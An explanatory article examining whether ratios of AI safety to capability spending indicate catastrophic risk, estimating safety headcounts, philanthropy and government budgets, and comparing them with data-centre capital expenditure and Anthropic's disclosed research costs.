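# Ratios of AI safety to capability research effort as indicators of catastrophic risk

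## What is a ratio of safety to capability effort, and what do people use it for?

Companies, universities and governments devote staff, money and computing power to making artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable. Some also work on preventing harm from those systems, on a much smaller scale. Journalists, campaigners and researchers often compare the two efforts as a ratio. *Faster Than Oversight*, an online collection of charts from Globaia, a non-profit that explains science to the public, gives a typical ratio of between 200 and 1,200 dollars spent on making AI more capable for each dollar spent on making it safer.

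Read literally, Globaia's ratio compares two sums of money and includes no probability. The capability total counts venture capital, corporate research and development, and government funding for more powerful systems. The safety total counts grants for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), governance and risk research. Safety researchers employed by AI companies aren't paid through grants, so the safety total may leave out their salaries, and the capability total may even include them as corporate research. Globaia acknowledges that such choices about what to count change the result. It also calls both totals approximate and asks readers not to cite the page as a primary research source, so the page is better evidence of how people use such ratios than of the true number.

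People also use these ratios to talk about danger. Globaia calls even the most generous version of its figure alarming. Concluding that a sum of money is alarming requires further premises, which depend on what the speaker wants to use the ratio for.

### Terms and units

Safety effort means the staff, money, compute or publications that go into preventing harm from AI systems. In the narrow sense it covers only work against catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of a powerful system or someone using one to design a pandemic. In the broad sense it covers work against any harm, down to wrong answers and biased decisions. Capability effort means the same four things when they go into making AI systems able to do more. The effort ratio is then

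$$\text{effort ratio} = \frac{\text{safety effort}}{\text{capability effort}}$$

with both quantities in the same unit. Globaia's figure runs the other way up, capability over safety. Turned round, it gives an effort ratio between 0.005 and about 0.0008.

The ratio depends heavily on the unit used to measure effort. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time, or several part-timers who add up to one. Dollars cover salaries and capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Compute is the chip time that a piece of work uses. Publications are easy to count from outside, but they measure what effort produces rather than the effort itself. If a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them on safety, and the safety staff use 1 percent of the research compute, its effort ratio is 1 to 9 by FTE and 1 to 99 by compute. If the company then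 builds a data centre that costs 500 times the safety team's budget, and an analyst counts the whole cost as capability spending, the dollar ratio drops below 1 to 500 even though staffing hasn't changed.

Writers often switch between units. Olson (2026), in the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, first says that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Three sentences later, she compares investment in safety roles with the money behind more powerful systems. These are different ratios, though both may well be lopsided. Olson also uses "safety" in a broad sense, since her worries include errors and effects on users' mental health. Someone who counted only work on catastrophic risk would count fewer people.

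### What a count of effort leaves out

An effort ratio measures inputs, which differ from outputs and outcomes. For example, a company might hire ten safety researchers (input), who write software that flags an AI agent exceeding its permissions (output), so that fewer agents do damage (outcome). The ratio reflects the hiring but doesn't measure the damage, which is what people worried about catastrophe care about.

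A ratio for a single year compares that year's effort and leaves out the work accumulated before it. A field that spent $10 million a year for ten years has $100 million of past work to draw on in year eleven, even if the money stops. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI lab in which safety research adds to a body of knowledge. That knowledge lowers the later hazard rate (the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet). The timing of safety research therefore matters as well as the quantity, because early knowledge is available for longer.

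The ratio at one point in time also doesn't show the trend. A field where capability outspends safety 50 to 1 may have improved from 100 to 1 or slipped from 20 to 1. Even the direction of the trend can depend on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or as a difference in dollars. If safety spending rises from $10 million to $20 million while capability spending rises from $1,000 million to $1,500 million, the ratio improves from 100 to 1 to 75 to 1, but the difference grows from $990 million to $1,480 million. Globaia writes that the gap is not closing, which in a case like this would be true of the difference in dollars but not of the ratio.

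### Neglect, targets and forecasts

The ratio was first used to argue that AI safety is neglected. In a 2017 forum discussion, *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on*, one contributor estimated that AI research received something like 100 times as much funding as AI safety research. The contributor thought it would be weird for a project to put only 1 percent of its effort into making sure that it does what it should. The conclusion is that an extra dollar spent on safety should do a lot, because few people work on it.

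Suppose safety research has diminishing returns, with progress equal to $k \ln S$, where $S$ is total safety spending and $k$ is a constant. One more dollar then buys about $k/S$ of progress, so a field ten times as large gets a tenth as much from the next dollar. Capability spending doesn't appear in that formula. If it doubled while $S$ stayed the same, the effort ratio would halve, but the next safety dollar would buy as much progress as before. (That progress would be worth more if the doubling had raised the stakes, but this is a separate premise.) So the neglect argument rests mostly on the absolute size of the safety field. People use the capability figure more rhetorically, to show what society can afford when it wants something.

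Neglect also does not establish that more money will help. The title of the post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* alleges a shortfall of more than a thousandfold (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). One commenter, who had not read the underlying paper, noted that the summary left out "how much AI risk reduction you get per dollar". Another comment was that the same money would save lives in global health with near certainty. An economist can answer these objections without comparing safety and capability budgets. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* starts from airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car and make death less likely, and uses the same reasoning to ask what a lower chance of an AI catastrophe would be worth. The answer is much more than current spending.

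A second group wants a target that companies can be held to. Gan cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project for minimum shares of compute, including one for transparent safety research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes a looser version without a number. If automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This scheme separates risky capability research from other capability research, which a single capability total does not. A target must be a quantity that a company controls and an outsider can check. Whether a company meets it can be judged without knowing how dangerous its models are. But companies can also meet a quota by relabelling their research, so a quota would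 give them a reason to present progress in capability as progress in safety, a practice known as safetywashing.

Forecasters want to use the ratio as an indicator of catastrophe, meaning a measurable quantity from which people infer one that they cannot measure directly. Shortform's *#1079*, a written summary of a podcast interview with the technology critic Tristan Harris, credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with a figure of 2,000 to 1 for capability over safety, and says that this leaves society exposed to unchecked risks. The summary gives no calculation for the figure, which is at least second-hand. Inferring risk from the ratio requires validity, the degree to which a measure reflects what people say it measures. If the ratio is valid, years or companies with a worse ratio should be more dangerous, other things equal.

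A figure can support the neglect argument without being any use to a forecaster, as Gan's model illustrates. Gan moves some of the customers' compute into safety research, most of it early, within a given limit on the services that customers may lose. If development at full speed would have had a 75 percent probability of ending in catastrophe, the extra safety work lowers that to 51 percent. If the starting probability was 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The starting probabilities and the effectiveness of safety research are assumptions. Granting them, the extra safety work is well worth having in both cases, which is all that the neglect argument needs. But a forecaster who knew only the budget and the rule for spending it could not tell whether the remaining risk was 51 percent or 14 percent.

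The reason is clearer if we convert the percentages to hazards. The probability of catastrophe is $P = 1 - e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. $H$ falls from about 1.39 to 0.71 in the dangerous case and from about 0.29 to 0.15 in the milder one, so safety work roughly halves the hazard in both. In this model, effort nearly determines the *proportion* of the hazard that is removed, but the initial hazard depends on the technology and can't be worked out from a budget.

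### Why some people read risk off the ratio

People who treat a lopsided ratio as a warning do so first because they lack a better indicator. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so its frequency can't be measured, and the expert estimates collected by Globaia range from zero to near certainty. There are, however, records of effort in accounts, grant databases and staff lists. They also argue that capability research keeps creating new risks, each of which requires work on protection. If effort produces progress in both fields, then spending hundreds of times more on capabilities for years should leave safety behind.

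They can add that the counting problems are smaller than they look. The two ends of Globaia's range differ by a factor of six, depending on what each total includes, but even the end more favorable to safety is far from parity. The argument also doesn't require the ratio to yield a probability. It only requires that forecasters should become somewhat more worried when the ratio worsens and somewhat less worried when it recovers.

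Russell also argues in the 2017 discussion that AI systems should do what people want as a matter of course. He compares this to civil engineering, where nobody speaks of building "bridges that don't fall down" because staying up is part of what a bridge is for. Getting AI systems to do what people want is, he argues, a hard unsolved problem that the research agenda had so far left out. On this view, the existence of a separate and tiny safety budget is a sign of that omission.

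### Why others do not

A low ratio can mean either that developers do little safety work or that they do it as part of ordinary engineering. An accountant who looked through a bridge-builder's books for separate spending on "bridges that don't fall down" would find almost none and would compute a ratio near zero, though most bridges stay up. If AI developers learned to build safety into ordinary engineering, their measured ratio might likewise fall as their systems got safer. Advocates of the ratio will answer that bridge-building is a mature discipline, and that nobody yet knows how to build the AI equivalent of a sound bridge. That seems fair as far as it goes, but someone still has to look inside the companies to find out why a ratio is low.

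A simpler complaint underlies this one, which is that spending on safety doesn't measure how much protection it provides. If a $40,000 car has $400 of airbags, the airbags are 1 percent of the price, the same share that looked so strange in 2017. But people judge airbags by how many people survive crashes. A cheap safety measure that works can protect people better than an expensive one that doesn't, yet the expensive one ranks higher by spending.

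A ratio of safety to capability effort also leaves out the compute used to serve customers. This may be much of a data centre's capacity, and it advances nobody's research, so Gan counts it separately. For example, a lab might use 60 units of compute for capability research, 6 for safety and 34 for customers. Moving 6 units from customers to safety gives 12 against 60, and moving 5 units from capability research to safety gives 11 against 55. Both changes make the ratio of safety to capability 1 to 5. In Gan's model, though, taking compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them. Two labs with the same ratio could therefore reach new capabilities at quite different times. Some safety work also advances capability, so it could count on both sides of the ratio.

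Safety and capability effort may not move independently. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest private funders of safety research, have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash in AI valuations would shrink capability budgets and safety grants together, and the ratio might barely change.

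## How much work on AI safety is there?

No official body adds up the world's work on AI safety, so people estimate it by counting staff, money or papers. Omissions distort these estimates more than estimates of capability research because the total is so small. Overlooking 300 people would hardly change an estimate of the AI industry's workforce, but it could cut an estimate of the technical safety field by a third.

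### Staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed public headcount. Stephen McAleese had estimated in 2022 that about 400 FTEs worked on AI safety, 300 on technical research and 100 on other work such as policy and advocacy. For the new count, he compiled a list of organisations using web searches and an AI research tool. He then estimated each organisation's FTEs from its team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its published work, and he calls each estimate "an intuitive guess". The estimates add up to 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organisations and 500 FTEs at 49 non-technical ones.

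His first version, published in September 2025, listed 620 technical FTEs at 68 organisations and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45, and people still quote those figures. A reader then noticed that the technical table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The corrected table lists it once, with 30. The rows now add up to 629 FTEs, or 604 without the three groups marked as closed, but the total printed underneath is still the old 645. The non-technical table still lists 489 FTEs at 45 organisations.

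McAleese also fitted curves to the number of FTEs in each year from 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve fits the technical staff best and grows by 21 percent a year. For non-technical staff, he fitted a straight line and gives growth of about 30 percent a year. That figure must be an average, because the percentage growth of a rising straight line falls over time.

These growth rates are less reliable than the headcounts. McAleese had no yearly staff records, so he assumed that every organisation has had its 2025 size since it started. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. DeepMind and two older institutes make up the 50 FTEs at the start of the curve, which then barely rises for five years. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were working on catastrophic risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of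 about 50 was too high. Growing from 50 FTEs in 2015 to 604 in 2025 takes 28 percent a year, while growing from 30 takes 35 percent. Another commenter had compared the 21 percent growth in safety researchers with growth of perhaps 30 to 40 percent among capability researchers, which would mean that safety was falling behind. With a corrected starting point, the two rates are too close to tell whether it was.

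The 2022 model had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20 percent below the new count. The new list also covers more organisations, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the field grew faster than expected. A longer list can change the total a lot. For example, McAleese estimated 100 non-technical FTEs for 2022, but the organisations in his 2025 table that already existed in 2022 have 294 between them. Some of them have surely hired since, but a good part of the apparent jump from 100 to 500 probably comes from better coverage.

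One commenter tried to turn this into a correction. Each edition raises the estimates for past years as well: the new one has more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, where the old one had fewer than 50. That is what would happen if McAleese kept discovering groups that had been at work for years. If the pattern holds, the commenter argued, the present count is 50 to 100 percent too low, and the technical field has somewhere between 900 and 1,200 FTEs. McAleese replied that the longer list may explain some of the revision, but that his method had also changed. In 2022 he let each organisation grow from one person to its current size, which gives lower figures for early years. So the commenter's correction is probably too large, though I have no quarrel

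 with its direction.

Several objections concerned who belongs on the list. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, pointed out that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. This leaves out academics who work on safety full time without using that label, and many Chinese groups. The researcher also put the center's technical staff at 18 FTEs, while the table listed 10. McAleese agreed with the main point and added that his total would also leave out someone who divides her time between benchmarks and alignment but considers herself a language model researcher.

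The table also includes some people whom a narrow definition of safety would leave out. It lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. A researcher there objected that the centre also covers AI ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of very powerful AI. That would make about 6 FTEs under the narrow definition, although all 25 might count under a broad one. McAleese said he had tried to include only the relevant fraction of each organisation and might have guessed too high.

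Counting trainees could change the total more than either correction. AI safety research fellowships expect to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. If each fellow does three months of full-time research, together they would supply 500 to 625 FTEs over the year, about as many as McAleese estimates for the whole technical field.

### Safety staff inside the large companies

McAleese counts only 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He told a surprised commenter that he had counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. Another commenter thought that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. The non-technical table lists another 10 FTEs each for OpenAI and DeepMind but has no row for Anthropic.

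Olson got a much higher figure in March 2026. The companies wouldn't give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. According to the full text of her column, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm found 373 such people among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or at most 3.4 percent.

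Anthropic has 119 of the 373, three times McAleese's figure. Half a year of hiring may explain some of the difference, but the definitions also differ. Glass.ai included people who keep AI systems secure, people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws). Olson describes the 373 as working full time on safety, which seems unlikely for the bug bounty participants.

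OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low and declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of every key team and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is reducing risks from advanced AI, but outsiders can't check this. Olson takes the lack of official figures as a hint that safety isn't the priority the companies claim. But she also notes that they rarely share how they build their models or what data they train on, and those are undoubtedly priorities, so their secrecy about safety staffing is weak evidence either way.

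Replacing McAleese's 105 FTEs for the same companies (he has none for xAI) with Glass.ai's 373 people would raise his overall total from about 1,100 to almost 1,400. This total would be a rough guide to the size of the field at best, because it would mix a broad definition for companies with a somewhat narrower one elsewhere.

### Donations

Charitable grants are the easiest money to trace, because large foundations publish many of theirs. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated that the world spent about $9 million a year on AI safety. By 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, put Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year, the low end of which is almost 28 times the 2017 estimate.

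Part of the uncertainty comes from how grants are counted. In 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million to spend over five years. An analyst can count this as $11 million in 2021 or as $2.2 million in each of the five years. Funders also give to one another. Open Philanthropy has supplied around half the income of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, so adding the two funders' grants together counts some money twice.

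Another mistake is to count all of a safety donor's giving as safety funding. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, donated more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. That matches the top of ChinaTalk's range, but it covers all their causes, and over the years the largest share of their giving has gone to global health. By the end of 2024, about 12 percent of Open Philanthropy's grants had gone to AI safety. The share may well be higher now, but we can't work it out from a total for all causes.

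The money and the headcount can be checked against each other. McAleese's tables list roughly 860 FTEs outside the large companies and the main government bodies. Dividing ChinaTalk's range by that number gives $290,000 to $700,000 per person. The low end is a believable cost for a researcher with an office and some computing. If the high end is right, the tables probably miss many people or much of the money pays for other things, such as compute, training programmes and political campaigns.

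Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, shows the same mismatch. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it runs on a $36 million grant, while McAleese lists it at 10 FTEs. Even at $700,000 per person per year, the grant would fund 10 people for five years, so Redwood probably now has more staff than the table shows.

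### Money that hasn't arrived yet

Employees and founders of AI companies may soon give far more than today's donors. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at that valuation. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a public benefit fund.

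None of this is a budget for AI safety. The likely recipients range from global health to animal welfare, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. KSL also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in *intended* philanthropy. Stan mentions a similar sum, $40 billion a year, under a headline about AI safety's funding wave, so a hurried reader could mistake all of it for safety funding.

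If the co-founders' $112 billion paid out 5 percent a year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $560 million a year, close to the top of ChinaTalk's current range. The gain would be $56 million if safety got 1 percent of the payout, and $2.8 billion if it got half. Nobody knows the share, so the size of the pledge is weak evidence about future safety funding. ChinaTalk predicts that Western AI safety philanthropy will go well beyond $1 billion by 2027.

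The pledge could also shrink. Chen asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted thought the chance was not that low, and reported that Anthropic's model Claude had put it at 10 percent. After such a fall the $112 billion would be about $22 billion. Older donors may be less exposed, at least directly. Forbes India put Tuna and Moskovitz's Anthropic stake at about $500 million, while his personal fortune and their foundation together held about $21 billion. (Their other investments could of course fall in an AI crash as well.)

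The number of grantmakers and recipient organisations also limits how quickly new money can be used. One former grantmaker estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. In American politics, Leicht argues in *The Flood*, only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to take large donations from AI company employees, and most of those groups share one political strategy. Donors might give these groups more money than they can use well, or hold off altogether. A count based on pledges could therefore rise sharply years before any additional researcher or lobbyist starts work.

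### Why China's independent sector has so little money

ChinaTalk's estimate covers Western donors because independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". This is mostly because of how Chinese charity works, not a shortage of rich people, since Forbes counts 539 Chinese billionaires worth a combined $2.2 trillion.

Under China's Charity Law of 2016, charities must register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and they work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government welcomes private money for schools and hospitals but doesn't want charities to set their own political agendas. Donors have followed its lead, giving 37 percent of donations to health and 25 percent to education in 2023. Donations totaled about $21 billion, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese total, while individuals gave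 67 percent of the American one. That difference probably matters for an unusual cause like AI safety, because a few individuals with strong views funded its growth in the West.

Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. The Overseas NGO Law, also passed in 2016, requires a foreign non-profit to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner. The public security authorities oversee the system. In the following years, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80 to 90 percent of their funding abroad to getting the same share at home.

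This leaves most of the work to state-run or state-backed institutions, such as Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Both also build AI models, and safety competes with their other work for resources. Counting only donations would therefore underestimate Chinese safety effort, putting it near zero, while counting the institutions' whole budgets would greatly overestimate it.

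Headcounts have similar problems. McAleese's tables don't list Shanghai AI Lab or the Beijing Academy, but count 10 FTEs at the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to ChinaTalk, that association started as a network of people already employed elsewhere, with no staff or budget.

### Government institutes and companies

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, is the best-funded body of its kind. According to a column in Mint, its annual budget is about £66 million, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has $10 million. The column also says the institute got £240 million from the British government in 2025. This looks like funding for several years, and counting it all as 2025 spending would overstate that year's total almost fourfold.

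McAleese counts 75 full-time equivalents at the British institute, 50 technical and 25 on governance, which implies funding of £880,000 per person. As with Redwood, either his count is too low or much of the money is spent on things other than the institute's own staff. Counting people would therefore give a quite different impression of the British government's contribution than counting money.

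Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, and their promises are not a reliable guide to it. According to Olson's column in Mint, OpenAI said in 2023 that it would devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research under a new team, then dissolved the team within a year. Multiplying staff by cost per person gives a rough estimate of spending. If each of the 373 people Glass.ai counted costs $500,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space, the four companies spend about $190 million on them. This leaves out the compute for their experiments, which could easily cost more than the people.

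Adding this to ChinaTalk's range and the two government budgets, at $1.30 to the pound, gives a total of roughly $530 million to $880 million a year. The true figure is probably higher, because this total excludes company compute, most university research and every government institute outside Britain and the United States. The total also mixes the narrow and broad senses of safety, because the company staff include people who work on everyday harms.

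### Papers

Counting publications captures some of the work that staff lists miss, including work by academics who never call themselves safety researchers. The simplest method is to search titles and abstracts for keywords such as "AI alignment". This misses papers that use other words and includes papers that use the same words in another sense ("alignment" also has meanings in translation and genetics). A classifier works better in principle. People label a sample of papers by whether they are about safety, train a program on the labels and run it on the whole collection.

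Classifiers have particular trouble with rare topics. Let $s$ be the true share of AI papers that concern safety, $r$ the fraction of safety papers that the classifier finds, and $f$ the fraction of other papers that it wrongly labels as safety. The measured share is then

$$m = rs + f(1-s)$$

Suppose a classifier finds 80 percent of safety papers and mislabels 1 percent of other papers as safety papers. If 2 percent of 100,000 papers concern safety, it correctly finds 1,600 of them and mislabels 980 others, so the measured share is 2.6 percent. If the true share is 0.5 percent, it finds 400 and mislabels 995 others, and the measured share of 1.4 percent is almost three times too high. An analyst needs both rates to recover the true share from the measured one, using $s = (m-f)/(r-f)$, where $s$ is the true share, $m$ is the measured share, $r$ is the fraction of safety papers the classifier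 finds, and $f$ is the fraction of other papers it mislabels.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research trends, estimated that about 2 percent of AI research articles between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. With the error rates above, a measured 2 percent would mean a true share of about 1.3 percent. If the classifier mislabelled only 0.2 percent of non-safety papers as safety papers, the true share would be about 2.3 percent.

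A published share of AI safety papers means little without its definition of safety, because the definition can change the share more than any classifier error. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI papers, 5 study how people might lose control of AI systems, 15 study how to stop small changes to an image from fooling a program, and 30 study privacy or bias. Safety makes up 0.5 percent of the papers if only the first group counts, 2 percent if the first two count, and 5 percent if all three do.

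Counting researchers by the labels they choose is quicker but less reliable. McAleese found 45 people on Google Scholar with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, an increase of almost 90 percent a year. His own estimate of the number of non-technical staff grows by about 30 percent a year. People add a tag when a topic becomes fashionable, so some of the newly tagged researchers were probably already doing the same work.

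Paper counts are most useful where there are few other records. McAleese's tables omit Shanghai AI Lab, for example, but the lab accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese frontier safety research kept by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Paper counts miss safety research that companies don't publish, but headcounts include the people doing it.

The table sets the main estimates side by side.

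| Measure | Value | Date | Scope | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, from McAleese | 604 FTEs at 67 organisations | 2025 | Mainly organisations that call themselves safety organisations | Too low |
| Non-technical staff, from McAleese | 500 FTEs at 49 organisations | 2025 | Policy, governance and advocacy | Unclear: includes broad institutes, misses unlabelled work |
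| Company safety staff, from Olson's column in Mint | 373 people | March 2026 | Four companies, broad sense of safety | Probably too low, though bounty hunters inflate it |
| Cost of those company staff | About $190 million a year | March 2026 | Assumes $500,000 per person, no compute | Too low |
| Philanthropy, from ChinaTalk | $250 million to $600 million a year | 2026 | Western donors | Unclear: multi-year grants and regranting blur it |
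| UK AI Security Institute, from Mint | About £66 million a year | 2026 | Whole budget | Small, if the reported budget is right |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from Mint | $10 million a year | 2026 | Whole budget | Small, if the reported budget is right |
| Safety share of AI articles, from the Emerging Technology Observatory | About 2 percent | 2017–2022 | Published research | Either way, depending on definition and classifier |

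## How much effort goes into capability, and why do published ratios differ?

Most estimates of annual spending on AI safety fall between $250 million and $900 million. Estimates for capability run from under $50 billion to over $2.5 trillion, depending on whether a writer counts research, data centres or all AI spending. The ratios below put capability first, as published ones usually do, so a bigger number means less effort goes into safety relative to capability.

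### Data centres and chips

The broadest total is all spending on AI worldwide. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, cite a projection of $2.52 trillion for 2026, up from $1.75 trillion in 2025. This total presumably includes spending that adds little to the capability of AI systems, such as what a bank pays for a customer service chatbot.

The capital expenditure of the largest technology companies is a narrower and firmer figure, drawn from company accounts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up their plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet (which owns Google), about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of $740 billion. SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, plans up to $88 billion more, bringing the total to $828 billion.

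These plans change during the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the four largest spenders, which planned to spend at least $640 billion as of January, $720 billion to $745 billion as of July and $720 billion to $740 billion as of October. The top of the range fell because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion after other companies delivered capacity late. The ratio would therefore have improved slightly between July and October, even though late deliveries don't improve safety.

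The accounting method makes a small difference too. For the first nine months of 2026, Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion in capital expenditure by the four companies. A Turkish financial article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, counts $496.7 billion in investment in data centres and other fixed assets. The gap of about 4 percent is probably due to leased equipment, which some companies include in their own totals.

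A much bigger problem is that a lot of this equipment isn't for AI research. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) calls the four companies' capital expenditure AI-related and projects that it will approach $750 billion for the year. But it also reports that in the third quarter Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion and Amazon Web Services $46 billion from customers, who run payrolls, websites and many other things on rented machines. Meta's data centres serve its social networks, SpaceX builds rockets, and Amazon buys property and equipment for its shops.

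Capital expenditure also records the whole price of a chip in the year of purchase, though the chip works for several years. To correct for this, an analyst can count only the part of the equipment's value that wears out in a given year. If equipment loses value evenly over its life, that part is

$$D = \frac{C}{L}\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}(1+g)^{-k}$$

where $C$ is this year's purchases, $L$ is the life of the equipment in years and $g$ is the yearly growth rate of purchases.

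The four companies bought 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If purchases grow 80 percent a year and equipment lasts five years, the formula puts the yearly cost at 43 percent of this year's purchases, or about $310 billion of the $730 billion in capital expenditure. Purchases probably grew more slowly in earlier years, which would make the true share somewhat higher. If purchases had stayed flat, no correction would be needed, because the wear on old equipment would equal the cost of the new. So capital expenditure exaggerates the yearly cost mainly during a boom, when people are also most likely to quote it.

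### What an AI company spends on research

The research budgets of AI companies are closer to what most people mean by capability effort, but they are harder to find. Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it went public. OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public and has postponed its listing until next year.

Anthropic's total running costs equal its revenue plus its operating loss. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion and the operating loss was $693 million, so costs were about $17 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter alone, so costs were $17.5 billion. By the same calculation, figures from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* give costs of $12.7 billion for all of 2025.

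When spending rises this fast, estimates of the yearly total depend heavily on the method. Doubling spending from the first half of 2026 gives $34 billion for the year, while multiplying third-quarter spending by four gives $70 billion. The second method assumes the company will keep spending at its latest pace, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth had already slowed by that quarter.

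Anthropic's *net* loss is a bad guide to its spending. Of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half, $72.4 billion came from a rise in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. The notes became more valuable mainly because Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Adding the net loss to revenue would put costs at $97 billion, almost six times the true figure.

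Running costs also include sales and service to customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* separates these from research. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers and at most $640 million to serve free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, almost five times as much as a year earlier.

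Total research and development spending must be higher, since it also includes salaries. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 66 percent of its revenue after paying for service to customers, partner fees and marketing, so those cost about $5.5 billion. The remaining running costs, about $11.4 billion, cover research and development, administration and other overheads. Research and development therefore cost between $5.9 billion and $11.4 billion in six months.

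Even the lower figure includes more than capability research. If Anthropic's lawyers use Claude to check a contract, that compute counts as internal use, and the safety teams' experiments presumably count as research. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, so outsiders can't subtract the safety experiments.

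The half-year figure is probably out of date. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, including almost $10 billion in the third quarter, which is more than in the first half.

Adding company research spending to technology giants' capital expenditure counts some money twice. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on computing from Amazon. Anthropic can pay a dollar of Amazon's investment back to Amazon for computing, and Amazon can then spend it on chips. A total that includes investment in start-ups, company research and capital expenditure would count that dollar three times. Globaia includes venture capital and corporate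 research in its capability total, and the high end of its range may well include capital expenditure.

Long contracts can also inflate a yearly ratio if their full value is divided by one year of safety spending. Financial Express puts Anthropic's spending commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute. Tom's Hardware had earlier added up about $800 billion of named deals and found that they ran for years, some until 2036. It estimated that the five largest would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything.

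### Military and other government spending

The US government spends far less on AI than the technology companies do, at least in contracts that mention AI. Denford and colleagues collected 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions included "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, or just under $3 billion a year.

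The same contracts could be worth $91.8 billion if agencies used them fully. Most of this potential value is in contracts that price each order separately, and agencies may never place many of those orders. A writer can therefore quote either $91.8 billion or $2.9 billion a year for the same contracts, depending on whether they want a large or small military total.

The Department of Defense accounts for 98.9 percent of the potential value. The Department of Health and Human Services has $138 million and NASA has $45 million.

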